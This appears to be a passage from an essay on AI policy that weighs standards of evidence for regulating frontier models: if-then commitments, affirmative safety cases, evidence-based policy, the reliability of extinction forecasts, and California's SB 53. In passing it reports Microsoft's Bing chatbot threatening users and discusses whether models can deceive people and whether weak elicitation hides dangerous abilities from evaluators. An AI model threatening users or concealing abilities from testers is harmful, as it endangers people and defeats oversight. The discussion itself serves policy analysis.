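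Cheaper tests can clear weak models, because a model that fails a prerequisite for the limit eval would presumably fail the limit eval too. Karnofsky reserves this procedure for safeguards that are expensive or take long to prepare. If a quick, cheap measure would remove most of a risk, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.

### Affirmative evidence of safety

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) argues that developers of powerful models should have to prove them safe. He objects that under voluntary company policies, a model is presumed safe until auditors show that it already has dangerous abilities, whereas other high-risk industries must demonstrate safety before they start. When the risk is human extinction, he argues, waiting for clear evidence defeats the purpose. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and others, applies the same principle to regulation.

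His description no longer fits every company, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards to models without proof that the models were dangerous. But they did so voluntarily, and he is still right that nobody could force them to in most places.

Miotti's model is nuclear power. Under the US nuclear regulator's 1986 safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the cancer deaths that people nearby would face from all other causes. This limits the size of the added risk, though Miotti describes it as a 0.1 percent chance of increasing cancer risks. It does not limit the chance that the safety analysis is wrong, so an AI law that copied it would still have to specify how sure the developer must be that the risk is below the limit.

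The strongest objection to the standard is that nobody can currently meet it, as Miotti admits. His examples of affirmative evidence include knowing every fact a model has learned and having a convincing case that it can't deceive people on its own. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises that a safety argument based on evaluations usually needs, and weak elicitation undermines both. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in testing is unlikely to cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will notice warning signs before a dangerous ability appears.

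If no developer can provide the evidence, the rule bans harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Miotti would accept much of that. He proposes prohibiting anyone except a single international institution from training models with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is one-hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility can defend this consistently, but it is a decision about the loss ratio, and better tests wouldn't change it for years.

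A weaker version, close to what OpenAI now asks of itself, would require the developer to show only that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptably low. This is more practical, although a law would still have to define "acceptably low".

### Rules that produce the evidence

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, insisting that regulation rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counters that a very high standard of evidence can be self-defeating. Legislators who won't require disclosure until they have proof of harm may never get that proof, because companies hold much of the relevant information and publish what suits them. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

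Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is skewed towards dangers that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 10 percent chance of failure on each flight would survive nine flights 39 percent of the time, so nine successes were weak evidence that it was safe. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more research to delay regulation.

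A company can ask for evidence out of self-interest and still be right that the evidence is weak, so this last point is a reason for suspicion but not a refutation. A better reply is that many people who call for evidence-based policy want a high standard only for strong measures. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise most, for example, reserves that standard for "highly committal policy" and also calls for incident reporting and monitoring. The two sides could therefore agree on a low standard for rules that produce information and a higher one for rules that restrict models. The cost rule gives the same answer, because unnecessary reporting does less harm than an unnecessary ban.

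Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that if-then commitments already satisfy both sides, because restrictions begin only when tests reveal a dangerous ability. Until then, a company only has to make a plan and keep testing. It would have governments hold companies to such commitments without dictating their content, which is close to what SB 53 does. But if the law doesn't specify how to read an unclear test result, a company whose results are all unclear can comply for years just by planning and testing.

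### Forecasts, models and history as evidence

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case against acting on estimates of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There are no similar cases and no reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI.

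Judgement doesn't fill the gap, because experts disagree and their past accuracy can't show who is right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among expert forecasters, after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster whose probabilities are always correct and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 percent. The two differ only on very unlikely events, and with a common scoring method it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which is better. So in practice, a track record can't expose a forecaster who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million.

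They conclude that a government shouldn't use such numbers to justify rules, such as limits on publishing model weights, to the people those rules would burden. They don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions, so the argument doesn't apply directly to a developer's trigger rule.

One reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate. Leaving a model unrestricted implies that the chance of danger is low enough to accept, and no record of past forecasts supports that judgement either. Capability thresholds also require only evidence about what a model can do, not a forecast of extinction. The objection is strongest when a severe restriction rests on a forecast alone.

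After the veto, Newsom asked for expert advice. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should include historical cases, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, as well as harms that have already happened. In their view, medicine can insist on randomised trials because its methods are mature, but the science of testing AI is not yet mature, and some of the possible harms are irreversible. Their approach would let policymakers consider a scenario for a threat that nobody has yet carried out.

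Admitting every kind of evidence could let each side choose the kind it likes. A simulation of an AI-assisted attack contains dozens of assumptions, and its author can usually find a set that gives an alarming or a reassuring result. The asteroid example suggests giving a model more weight when people have checked its parts against observations, which would partly address this problem. Neither the eight principles in the California report nor SB 53, which endorses the group's work in its opening findings, specifies how much weight a simulation should have against a trial that found no effect. A developer in California can therefore publish both and decide for itself which one counts.
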